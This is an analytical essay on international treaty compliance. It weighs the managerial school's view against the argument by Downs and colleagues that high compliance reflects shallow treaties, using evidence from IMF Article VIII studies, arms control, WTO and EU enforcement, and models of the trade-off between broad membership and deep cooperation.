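# Treaty Compliance and Depth of Cooperation: The "Good News about Compliance" Argument

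## What high compliance does and does not show

No world government enforces treaties, and a state that breaks one seldom faces a court with power over it. Even so, by the early 1990s a group of law and politics scholars had concluded that states mostly keep their treaties, without much threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states keep most of their treaties largely because most treaties require little of them. On this view, a good record under undemanding treaties is poor evidence of how states would behave under demanding ones.

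Compliance is how closely a party's behaviour matches what the agreement requires. Effectiveness is how much the agreement changes behaviour or reduces the problem it addresses, whether or not the parties comply fully. Enforcement is any penalty, imposed by an institution or by other parties, that offsets a violator's gain from cheating. It includes trade reprisals as well as court fines.

### The managerial school

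Downs and colleagues called the optimists the managerial school, whose classic statement is *On compliance*, by the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes (1993). Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply, and they give three reasons. Officials do not have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they follow the rule by default. States consent to treaties only after long negotiation at home and abroad, so the result usually fits their interests at least roughly. Governments, like people, also feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes argue that states rarely defy treaties deliberately and that most apparent breaches have one of three other causes.

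Treaty language is often ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, prohibited import quotas, so lawyers for the Nixon administration devised an arrangement under which Japanese steel producers "volunteered" to limit their American sales. Whether that broke the treaty was open to argument. Some states cannot do what they promised. Four years after the signing of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries without the expertise to produce the figures. Finally, the changes in industry and society that a treaty calls for take years, so a party that is on course can look like a violator if it is assessed early. Downs and colleagues later restated this last cause as "uncontrollable social or economic changes", but the Chayeses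 meant changes that the treaty itself demands.

The Chayeses would address ambiguity with better procedures for settling disputes, and weak capacity with technical and financial help. Transparency, meaning reliable information about what each party is doing, brings national policy into line over time. All of these measures support what they call jawboning, in which other parties press the suspected violator to explain itself until it runs out of excuses and must either conform or openly flout the rule. The Chayeses regard military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful efficacy, and would play down coercion "except in egregious cases".

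One of their examples is a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which stood seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border although a 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only along the edge of a country's territory. After years of argument, the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, so the Soviet Union faced a threatened penalty as well as argument.

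Downs and colleagues attribute four claims to the school: compliance is generally quite good; states have achieved it with little attention to enforcement; the remaining compliance problems call for management, not enforcement; and management is the key to future regulatory cooperation. They agree that violations are infrequent and that strongly enforced regulatory agreements are rare, and they grant that nothing is wrong with this in itself. But they object to drawing policy advice from this record, an inference they call "dangerously contaminated by selection problems".

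### The selection argument

A selection effect is a misleading pattern that arises when something related to the outcome determines which cases are available to observe. Downs and colleagues introduce the idea with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But an orchestra that cannot rehearse can still avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky, so she cannot judge the effect of the cuts from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the programme.

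Put treaties in place of concerts, violations in place of mistakes and enforcement in place of rehearsals, and the argument runs as follows.

1. States choose their treaties from a very large set of possible ones.
2. Those possible treaties differ in how strongly they tempt the parties to cheat, and so in how much enforcement they would need.
3. Governments can see this in advance, and they rarely spend much time and effort on an agreement that they expect parties to violate continually.
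4. So the treaties that exist lean towards those that states will keep without much enforcement.
5. The compliance rate among existing treaties is therefore no guide to how states would behave under the treaties they passed over.

High compliance could mean either that states would comply with any agreement they might sign, even without enforcement, or that they sign only agreements that need little enforcement.

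These steps are hard to dispute, but they only remove a piece of evidence and do not show which of the two worlds is the actual one. To show that, Downs and colleagues need two further factual claims. The first is that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway, so that a state would gain very little even from an unpunished violation. The second is that many important regulatory problems are mixed-motive games, in which all gain from cooperating but each gains more by cheating while the others cooperate. In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, no party gains by departing from the rule once the others follow it, so a treaty could change behaviour a great deal and still hold without penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that "the argument fizzles" if mixed-motive problems matter much less than game theorists assume.

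### Depth and its baselines

Treaties have no established measure of difficulty, as a Mahler symphony does for players, so Downs and colleagues propose depth of cooperation. Ideally, a treaty's depth would be the share it captures of the collective benefit that perfect cooperation would yield in that policy area. Since it is very hard to say what an ideal treaty would deliver, they instead define depth as the size of the change a treaty requires, compared with how states would have behaved without it. Depth in this sense refers to what the treaty requires rather than what it achieves, because compliance is judged against the same requirements.

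The practical definition needs a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what the parties would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the status quo at the time of signing or a projection of the year-to-year trend before it, and admit that both are crude. The ideal and practical definitions can also disagree. Where cooperation has little to offer, a treaty might achieve all the possible gains and still look shallow by the practical definition, because achieving them required only a slight change in behaviour.

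High compliance does not show that a treaty changed behavior, which has to be measured against what the parties would have done without it. Suppose a group of countries emits 100 units of a pollutant, and cleaner technology would reduce this to 92 without any treaty. If Treaty A caps emissions at 95, the countries can comply without doing anything they would not have done anyway. If Treaty B caps emissions at 60 and the countries only get down to 70, they have violated it, but they still emit 22 units less than they would have without a treaty.

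| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without a treaty | 92 | 92 |
| Cap | 95 | 60 |
| Actual emissions | 92 | 70 |
| Compliance | full | 10 units over the cap |
| Departure required (depth) | 0 | 32 |
| Reduction due to the treaty (effect) | 0 | 22 |

Ranking the two treaties by compliance puts A first, although A changes nothing and the violated treaty removes 22 units of emissions. A also appears to have worked when the status quo is the baseline, because emissions stood at 100, the cap required a cut of 5, and the parties cut 8. A projection of the earlier trend would show that A had no effect, provided that it pointed to 92. But if emissions had been about to level off at 100 without the treaty, that projection would be misleading, and A would have had some effect.

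Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes cases in which compliance was high although the treaty did little to change behaviour. He defines effectiveness as the observable, desired change in behaviour that a rule brings about, and leaves aside whether the rule solves the underlying problem, because too many other things affect that. By this measure the whaling treaties achieved almost nothing for most of their history. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Raustiala notes that even this compliance is now in doubt, since evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union falsified its catch figures. Economic collapse, rather than any policy, brought the former Soviet states into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties.

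His example of the opposite pattern, improvement despite noncompliance, comes from domestic law. Los Angeles had failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act, yet the number of days on which its ozone pollution exceeded the limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. He acknowledges that other causes may have contributed, so the baseline problem applies here too.

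### Who joins: the IMF's Article VIII

So far, selection has meant that states write easy treaties. Selection can also affect membership, because the states that join a treaty may be the ones that would have done what it requires anyway. A treaty could then demand little of its members even if it would demand much of states in general. Selection of members is easier to study statistically, since researchers can compare states that joined with states that stayed out. One dispute about it concerns Article VIII of the treaty governing the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

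States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict the current account, which means roughly that their residents may freely pay foreigners for goods and services. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tested whether the promise changes behaviour, using yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in about 26 percent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with about 76 percent for non-signatories (1,326 of 1,746). After controlling for observable factors such as economic growth, the balance of payments and the use of IMF credit, Simmons estimated that signing reduced the likelihood of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points. Her explanation was that restricting payments does more damage to a government's reputation with markets if it has made a legal commitment not to.

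Von Stein (2005) objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that much of the change comes before states sign. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before signing. This is partly because the IMF first encourages members to lift their restrictions and usually urges them to sign once they have done so. Some factors that lead governments both to lift restrictions and to sign, such as a commitment to liberal economic policy, appear in no dataset, so an ordinary regression attributes their effect to the treaty.

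Von Stein corrected for selection by estimating three equations together, one for the decision to sign, one for restrictions among signatories and one for restrictions among non-signatories. Each equation has an error term for unmeasured factors. If the unmeasured factors that make a state more likely to sign also make it less likely to restrict, the error terms correlate negatively, and the model can estimate that correlation and correct for it. The estimated correlation was −0.53 for signatories, which is strong evidence of selection, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After the correction, the treaty's estimated effect was 13 percentage points for countries in their first year without restrictions, and almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII may work mainly as a screen, because reaching the point of signature is demanding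 enough to keep out governments that would not comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that treaties can both screen and constrain. A burdensome commitment should attract mainly governments that intend to keep it, so their theory predicts evidence of screening. A government that signed in good faith may later want to renege in a crisis, but comply because it signed. Even the improvement before signature might be due to the treaty, if governments were preparing for an obligation they planned to take on.

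They also argued that the correction for selection explained little of the drop in the estimate from 27 points. When they ran von Stein's model with the correlations fixed at zero, which removes the correction, the estimate for a country one year past its last restriction was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when the correlations were free. Most of the drop therefore came from other choices, especially how the model handles time. They also found that one variable in the signing equation marks the years after signature and so predicts signatory status perfectly, which leaves a model of this type without a valid solution. But their rerun does not help their case at two years past the last restriction, where the estimated effect is about 2 points without the correction and 1 with it. In this specification, the treaty's influence fades whatever one assumes about selection.

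They used matching instead. They followed 66 signatories from four years before signature to one year after, and looked for comparable cases among 1,634 other six-year periods. A match had to have the same average record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated probability of signing. That estimate drew on three stand-ins for political will, which were an open capital account, membership of the GATT or its successor, and democracy. Between 42 and 47 of the signatories had a match, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. Signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature (95 percent interval from −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points the year after (3.9 to 43.1).

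Those intervals are wide, and matching can balance only measured variables, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. The matched signers also look unusual, since about 66 percent of them still had restrictions in the year before they signed, whereas von Stein's figure for signers in general had fallen to 31 percent by then. The estimate seems to apply to countries that signed before reforming, where a treaty can make the most difference, and is a poor guide to those that reformed first.

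The raw fifty-point gap therefore greatly overstates the effect of Article VIII. The article probably did constrain states somewhat, at least for the first year or two, but estimates of how much depend on modelling choices that the data do not settle. Even the larger estimates leave most of the argument by Downs and colleagues intact, because they concern who signs a given treaty, not which treaties get written. They do count against any version of the argument in which treaties merely record what states would have done anyway. And if governments kept their promise to protect their reputation with markets, violators did face a penalty, though it came from markets rather than the IMF.

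### The charge against the Chayeses

*On Compliance* adopts a propensity to comply as a working assumption, useful to people who want to improve compliance. Chayes and Chayes write there that the general level of compliance "cannot be empirically verified", so the work does not contain the finding that compliance is generally good, which Downs and colleagues describe as the foundation of the managerial school. Chayes and Chayes also complain that scholars keep repeating the international lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" without supplying evidence for it. They ask how one would score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

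In a review of the field, *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) likewise argued that a compliance rate needs a denominator, and that it is far from clear what that would be. This problem also affects the argument of Downs and colleagues, who accept the good compliance record as fact. Raustiala added that Henkin's remark, even if true, would be consistent with legal rules simply mirroring what states already do.

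The Chayeses also knew the difference between compliance and effectiveness. In a footnote, they cite the whaling quotas as a case in which the parties complied fully and the whale population crashed. But they accept compliance, with a caution, as a "fair first approximation surrogate for effectiveness", because treaties ordinarily aim at behaviour that will ease the problem. The criticism applies to this approximation, because if governments consider what they can easily keep when they write treaties, compliance would be high whether or not the treaties had any effect.

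The two sides are closer on selection than the 1996 article suggests. Chayes and Chayes had written in 1993 that expectations about compliance shape the bargain, that essential parties may refuse stringent rules if they doubt that compliance will follow, and that the result may be a looser agreement. They drew a more hopeful conclusion from this than Downs and colleagues did. They observed that a common solution is to start with a "low obligational ante" and raise it as experience grows, as the ozone treaties did, going from no substantive obligations in 1985 to a 50 percent cut in 1987 and an agreed phase-out in 1990. They also included coercion in their history, reporting that Japan accepted a temporary moratorium on whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions.

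They offer no evidence that obligations can keep rising without more enforcement. They close by recommending assistance and persuasion as suited to "the needs and capacities of the contemporary international system", a judgement based on experience with the treaties of the time. Downs and colleagues deny that this experience carries over to steeper cuts in arms, tariffs or pollution, where a party would have much more to gain by cheating.

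## Do deeper agreements need more enforcement?

Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements require more punishment to sustain. They derive this from a model of two countries with tariffs against each other, then look for the same pattern in the history of arms, trade and environmental treaties.

### The tariff model

Two states each set a tariff on the other's goods. Each government wants the other's tariff to be low but gains from keeping some tariff of its own, since protected industries reward politicians for the protection. Without a treaty, both charge 100 percent. A treaty commits them to equal cuts, and either can cheat by raising its tariff while the other complies.

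A government gains very little by cheating on a small tariff cut, because a tariff slightly below its preferred one is almost as good for it. Each further cut hurts the government more than the last, so the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. In the approximation in the article's appendix, doubling a small cut quadruples the gain from cheating but only about doubles the treaty's benefit.

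The deterrent is a suspension of the treaty. If one state breaks it, even modestly, both go back to 100 percent for a fixed number of periods. Let G be the gain from one period of cheating, T the treaty's benefit per period, n the number of periods of punishment, and δ the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of benefit a period from now. Cheating does not pay as long as

G ≤ T(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

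Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. A cheater then loses 1.85 times T from two periods of punishment, 7.6 times T from ten periods, and 19 times T if the suspension never ends.

With these settings, a 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, but each added period helps less than the one before, and even an endless suspension supports a cut of only 37.19 percent, which leaves tariffs at about 63 percent. For deeper cuts, a country gains more from one period of cheating than from everything the treaty would bring afterwards. The exact figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose and do not describe any real pair of countries, but the general pattern holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

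The penalty must be at least as large as the violator's gain, but it need not equal the harm to the victim or take the same form as the offence. This matters because the managerial school doubts that retaliation works. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell argued that a single violation is seldom worth retaliating against, and that breaking the treaty in return hurts parties that complied. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, answered that other states need not punish pollution by polluting. They can instead impose a fine, withdraw part of their diplomatic missions or halt talks on an unrelated subject.

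In a coordination game, a state gains nothing by cheating (G is zero), so even a deep treaty needs no punishment. Downs's examples are the rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notifying other states of a nuclear accident. He allows one exception, when a state that has grown more powerful breaks a rule to renegotiate it on better terms. The link between depth and enforcement therefore applies only where states gain by cheating, and we cannot tell from game theory how many international problems are of that kind.

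### Shallow treaties and some deep ones

If enforcement does not matter, many treaties should have required states to change course sharply while providing for little or no punishment. Downs and colleagues looked for such treaties among American arms control agreements since 1945 and found few. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles and improve their existing weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant cuts in launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles allowed on each bomber, could grow by 50 to 70 percent.

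Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also judged the Montreal Protocol shallow, although it appeared to require large cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals. They relied on two economic analyses from 1994. Scott Barrett concluded that the protocol might not have raised global net benefits much above what countries would have achieved without cooperating. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that it codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the cuts came before ratification.

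That timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments and firms may cut early when they expect a treaty to bind them. The same problem arose with the IMF's Article VIII. The 1994 verdict also fits the protocol's original 50 percent cut better than the phase-out its members agreed in 1990. Downs later gave a reason why even large cuts might create little temptation to cheat. American producers had developed substitutes for CFCs, so firms such as DuPont had an incentive to lobby for the treaty. A treaty can therefore require a large change in behaviour and still be easy to comply with.

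Three arms agreements are harder to fit into the argument. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated whole categories of missile, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe reduced those forces dramatically, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. None had much formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that they have "no easy answer". They are inclined to count these as deep agreements that needed little enforcement, but they doubt the baseline for measuring depth, because it describes the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. They write that nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's conduct during and after the Second World War.

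The answer fits START better than INF. The two governments signed INF four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so the answer holds for INF only if Mikhail Gorbachev's government would have scrapped the missiles without the treaty. Downs and colleagues present no evidence that it would have.

Another possible answer is that these treaties were enforced informally. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, reads the 1996 article as showing that both superpowers expected punishment for any dramatic breach of some of their arms agreements, although the texts provided for none. This is plausible, since either side could have rearmed. But if an unspoken threat to rearm counts as enforcement, then almost every treaty between armed rivals is enforced, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

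Near the end of their article, Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have led to more cooperation and compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They still argue for enforcement, partly because governments know roughly how to use penalties but know little about how to change prices or ideas to get an arms treaty.

### Depth and enforcement rising together

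A policy area whose rules tighten over time offers a better test, because much else about it stays the same. Downs and colleagues point to world trade. Under the GATT, panels ruled on disputes, but either party could veto a panel's report, and members used authorised sanctions only once. The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, lowered many trade barriers and also removed the veto. A report now takes effect unless every member rejects it. If the losing state neither withdraws the offending measure nor pays compensation, the winner automatically gets permission to retaliate. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this stronger enforcement.

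*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) reports that the number of cases members brought rose from fewer than five a year under the GATT to about thirty under the WTO. But the WTO's penalties compensate the injured state, and the tariff model helps to explain why this is a weakness, since compensation can be smaller than what the violator gains. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Union (EU) accepted the ruling and the complainants' right to compensation but kept its ban. By April 2000, states had refused to comply with four of the WTO's 32 final decisions.

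The 1996 article's other example is European integration. The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, deepened integration and strengthened the European Court of Justice's power to punish violations. It is less clear that governments accepted stronger enforcement in exchange for deeper integration, because the Court created much of the enforcement itself. As Tallberg recounts, the Court ruled in the early 1960s that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that this law overrode national law. It later made governments liable for losses that their violations caused to individuals and companies, a form of sanction that governments had decided against. In trade and in Europe, a growing desire for integration could also have produced both deeper commitments and stronger courts.

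Downs and two colleagues later tested statistically whether deeper agreements have stronger enforcement. They examined fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration. Five provided for responses too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action" by other states. The remaining ten specified sanctions, a procedure for imposing them, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for enforcement and depth, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two, significant at the 1 percent level.

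Downs could have scored depth by the change in behaviour that an agreement requires, but he used the change it has actually brought about. He estimated this by comparing the situation at signing with recent published accounts of the agreement's impact. By the definitions used so far, his score is closer to effectiveness than to depth. The correlation could therefore arise because states attach penalties to demanding agreements, as the theory predicts, or because penalties make agreements of any depth work better. Either explanation would support the case for enforcement, but only the first would show that states agree to more enforcement when agreements are deeper. Because the baseline is the situation at signing, the score also includes any improvement that was already under way.

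Even a perfect measure of depth would not show whether the penalties were necessary, because governments might attach them to demanding agreements in the mistaken belief that they help. Downs acknowledges this and says the cleanest test would compare many deep agreements that differed only in whether they had enforcement. States seldom create deep agreements without enforcement, so the comparison is hard to make. As exceptions, he cites eleven international fisheries commissions that issued ambitious rules with weak enforcement. Compliance was poor until enforcement became stronger. According to Downs and colleagues, the developed states responsible for many of the violations could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other countries were likely to ignore the rules.

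### Are violations deliberate?

Downs and colleagues expect selection to distort the record of violations less than the record of treaties. States may sign few agreements they are tempted to break, but those few should produce a disproportionate share of the violations. If the managerial school is right, violations should instead come mostly from unclear rules, weak capacity and the slow pace of change.

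Their main military example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. They call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. They report that two American aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. They also list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced and had 18-inch guns, although the treaty allowed only 16-inch ones.

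The *Yamato* does not belong on this list. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934) acknowledged Japan's notice that it would terminate the treaty, which remained in force until the end of 1936. Japan did not sign the successor treaty, and in March 1937 it declined that treaty's 14-inch limit on guns, as the British foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1937). Japan hid the size of the *Yamato*, but it was not bound by any treaty limit when work on the hull began in November 1937.

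Other cases support the claim better. Italy began building the *Gorizia* in 1930, while the treaty was in force, and the finished ship displaced about 11,700 tons against a limit of 10,000. In 1935 and 1936, France began building battleships that took it over its tonnage limit. When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had itself undermined naval disarmament by making a separate agreement with Germany. Neither confusion about the rules nor a lack of means explains such conduct.

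The case of the *Yamato* also involves legal withdrawal, which the simple tariff model leaves out. Japan gave notice under the treaty's own terms. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* gives Japan's aim as ending the system of ratios, which allowed it three tons of capital ships for every five that Britain or the United States had. A state can thus escape a demanding obligation by leaving, without adding a violation to the compliance record. Suspending the treaty does not punish a state that wants to be rid of it, so a deep agreement may need some other penalty for leaving as well as for cheating.

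The list of breaches is longer in trade. Downs and colleagues count European subsidies to oilseed producers, American sugar quotas, Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus imports, and Canadian restrictions on exports of unprocessed fish as violations of GATT rules or norms. They trace most of these breaches to domestic industries that wanted protection and could reward politicians for it. Downs adds that governments may have kept the GATT's penalties low on purpose, because each knew it might want to break the rules itself in a severe recession. On this account, they wanted penalties high enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency.

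The examples show that deliberate violations matter, but not how common they are. Downs and colleagues chose these examples as prominent counterexamples and say they are not typical. The Chayeses had claimed only that deliberate defiance is rare, not that it never happens.

Downs also argues that the managerial causes are often partly deliberate. Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they could not agree on anything clearer, in which case a later meeting to clarify it will probably fail for the same reason. A government can claim that a rule is ambiguous to excuse a breach. It can also lack capacity because it chose not to spend money on oversight, and if other states respond with aid, they may teach everyone that non-compliance is rewarded. These warnings are reasonable for individual cases, but Downs does not estimate how many cases they fit.

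### Combining penalties with help and transparency

Both schools cite the history of oil pollution from tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. According to Downs and colleagues, who draw on Mitchell's research, discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed approach and required tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which keep the seawater that steadies an empty ship separate from its oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect.

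Downs and colleagues attribute compliance to the penalty. Port authorities could detain a tanker without the right certificate or bar it from doing business, and each day of detention cost the operator some $20,000, far more than the usual fines. On the managerial reading, the rule itself mattered more, because an inspector can see in port whether a ship has the tanks, whereas a discharge on the open sea may go unseen. The equipment rule made violations both easier to detect and more expensive, so the episode cannot show how much each change contributed. Inspection and detention would each have achieved little without the other. The penalties also fell on private shipowners, who are much easier to punish than governments.

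Tallberg argues that penalties and management work best together, and takes the EU as his main case. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, first offers states money, training and guidance so that they can comply. It then monitors them, partly through complaints from citizens and firms. If it suspects a violation, it talks to the government informally before it sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion setting out the legal case, and finally refers the matter to the Court. Since 1993, a state that ignores a judgment has also risked a daily fine.

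Most disputes between the European Commission and member states end at an early stage. Between 1978 and 2000, the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to the twelve states that were members before 1995. It issued reasoned opinions in 38 percent of these cases and referred 11 percent to the European Court of Justice. Between 1997 and 2000, it proposed fines of 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day in 21 cases. The Court had to impose a fine in only one of them, against Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

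These figures could mean that fines hardly matter or that the threat of them works very well. Downs points out that successful deterrence would make punishment rare. Before 1993, the EU Commission could not propose fines, and governments left a growing number of judgments unimplemented, some for many years. Once it gained that power, the Commission was able to reduce the backlog, including an eleven-year-old judgment against France. So fines probably mattered most for the stubborn cases. But for much of the period, the Commission settled cases without any power to seek fines, which suggests that negotiation, publicity and the prospect of losing in court also contributed substantially to compliance.

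Tallberg also finds evidence that states violate EU law both because compliance is costly and because they lack the capacity to comply. Directives on air pollution followed the German approach, so Germany had almost nothing to change, while Spain faced high costs and refused to implement them, as the depth argument predicts. Finland was in breach because the self-governing Åland Islands controlled some of the necessary legislation and were slow to pass it. A larger fine would not have given the central government the legal powers it lacked. Once Finland found a way to deal with the delays, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

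To create its single market, the EU required member states to put about 220 directives into national law by late 1993. Many of the directives exposed protected industries to competition, which gave governments more reason to resist, and the volume gave legislatures more work than they could finish on time. The number of infringement proceedings doubled in the first half of the 1990s. A rise in violations after an agreement deepens is therefore not enough to show that stronger penalties are the remedy.

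Tallberg's example from outside Europe is the ozone treaties. Advice and financial help dealt with most violations, but Russia's persistent failure to meet its commitments was resolved only after other institutions threatened penalties. But he doubts that many other agreements could copy the EU. States rarely bring cases against each other because they fear retaliation, so the EU lets an independent commission and private citizens bring them instead. He suggests that most governments would not want to give up that much control.

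## Does wider membership make agreements shallower?

If deep agreements need strong enforcement and many governments resist it, one option is to exclude those governments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this possibility at the end of their 1996 article. A regime could admit only states that would seldom need to break its rules. Its members might gain more from deeper commitments and firmer penalties than they lost by excluding the others. This could explain why many deep regimes are small and large ones tend to be shallow. The three scholars wrote that they did not know whether states really face this choice between wider membership and deeper cooperation.

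Breadth is how many of the relevant parties have joined an agreement. The supposed trade-off is that admitting each reluctant state lowers what all the other members commit to. One example in the 1996 article is the Mediterranean Plan, whose negotiators reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping and providing no enforcement. Pollution then increased. But one broad, weak agreement cannot show that breadth caused the weakness, because a smaller group of the same governments might have agreed on just as little.

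### Admitting the keenest states first

The same three authors returned to the question in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, states differ in how much cooperation they want, and the members vote on a single level that applies to all of them. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the idea with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water. State 1 wants the least pollution and state 11 wants the most. He replaces the original two-thirds rule with simple majority voting, but this change does not affect the point.

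In a majority vote, the limit preferred by the middle member wins, because that member and everyone on one side of it will vote against any move to the other side. If all eleven states join, the common limit is the one state 6 prefers, but if only states 1 to 5 join, it is the much stricter one that state 3 prefers.

The smaller group makes deeper cuts but leaves six states free to pollute as they like. Downs and colleagues therefore recommended that the keenest states start the agreement and set a demanding level, and that others join later, once they are willing to accept something close to it. On this view, the agreement can end up both deep and wide. They expected large agreements that began with few members to become deeper than those that began with many.

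Evidence from trade supports part of the argument. Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, examined 234 agreements that liberalise trade among their members. When several states signed their first agreement together, larger groups settled for less depth, which Chacha and Nussipov attribute to their more varied preferences. They found no such trade-off in follow-up agreements, where the parties could build on what they had learned, or in agreements between a regional bloc and an outsider, where talks resemble a two-party negotiation. Starting size seems to matter, but a group that starts large may still be able to deepen its cooperation later.

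### When each state has its own limit

Gilligan objects to the assumption of a single common level. Even in the group of five, it has the odd result that states 1 and 2 could pollute more than they did before the treaty and still comply. More importantly, it creates the trade-off between wide membership and depth. Suppose two committed states have agreed on strict limits and want a reluctant third state to join. The third state wants to keep polluting but does not want its neighbours to pollute more, so relaxing their limits would not make the treaty more attractive to it. If it receives a looser limit of its own, still below its current emissions, all three states gain.

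In his formal model, each state i emits an amount xᵢ, has a preferred level zᵢ for its own emissions, and would like everyone else's to be zero. Its payoff is

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²

where the sum covers all the other states. Without a treaty, each state emits its preferred amount. To make a treaty, one state, chosen at random, proposes a separate cap for each member. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining starts again, possibly with a different proposer. Each state must therefore get enough to prefer signing now to waiting for another offer. It must also get enough to prefer compliance to cheating, which the others would punish by returning to their old emissions for a time. The proposer has no reason to offer more than this.

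Now suppose the proposer brings in one more state and obtains even a small cut from it. Every existing member is better off, so each would accept a somewhat stricter cap than before. When the proposer tightens one member's cap, the others benefit again and will accept stricter caps too. Gilligan proves that adding a member never loosens anyone's cap except the proposer's. The proposer usually keeps part of the gain by loosening its own cap, but not by enough to offset the other cuts.

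In his numerical example, four states would like to emit 1 unit each and a fifth would like to emit 2. State 1 is the proposer.

| | State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | State 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without state 5 | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

State 5 cuts its emissions by only a third, but its entry also lowers the other four states' combined emissions from 1.465 to about 0.84.

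State 5 would still rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts without committing to any itself. Its payoff is −0.549 if the other four make a treaty without it and −0.739 if it joins. It signs only because, in the model, its refusal would block the treaty and the cuts that come with it. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. His argument shows that a reluctant member need not weaken the others' commitments, but not that a reluctant state will join.

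The payoff formula also leaves out commercial rivalry, so a state in the model does not object to making a deeper cut than another state. A government whose steelmakers compete with those of state 5 might refuse a strict cap unless state 5 accepted one too, which would bring back the pressure for a common level.

Some agreements do need a common level. The European Community's members adopted a single external tariff, and some had to raise their duties on frozen chicken to match it, which led the United States to retaliate. A currency union has one money supply, and European governments discussed letting a "hard core" of states go ahead while others waited. They also set conditions on budget deficits and inflation that would keep out countries likely to favour looser policies. Members may also need the same rule when a shared standard is the whole purpose of the agreement.

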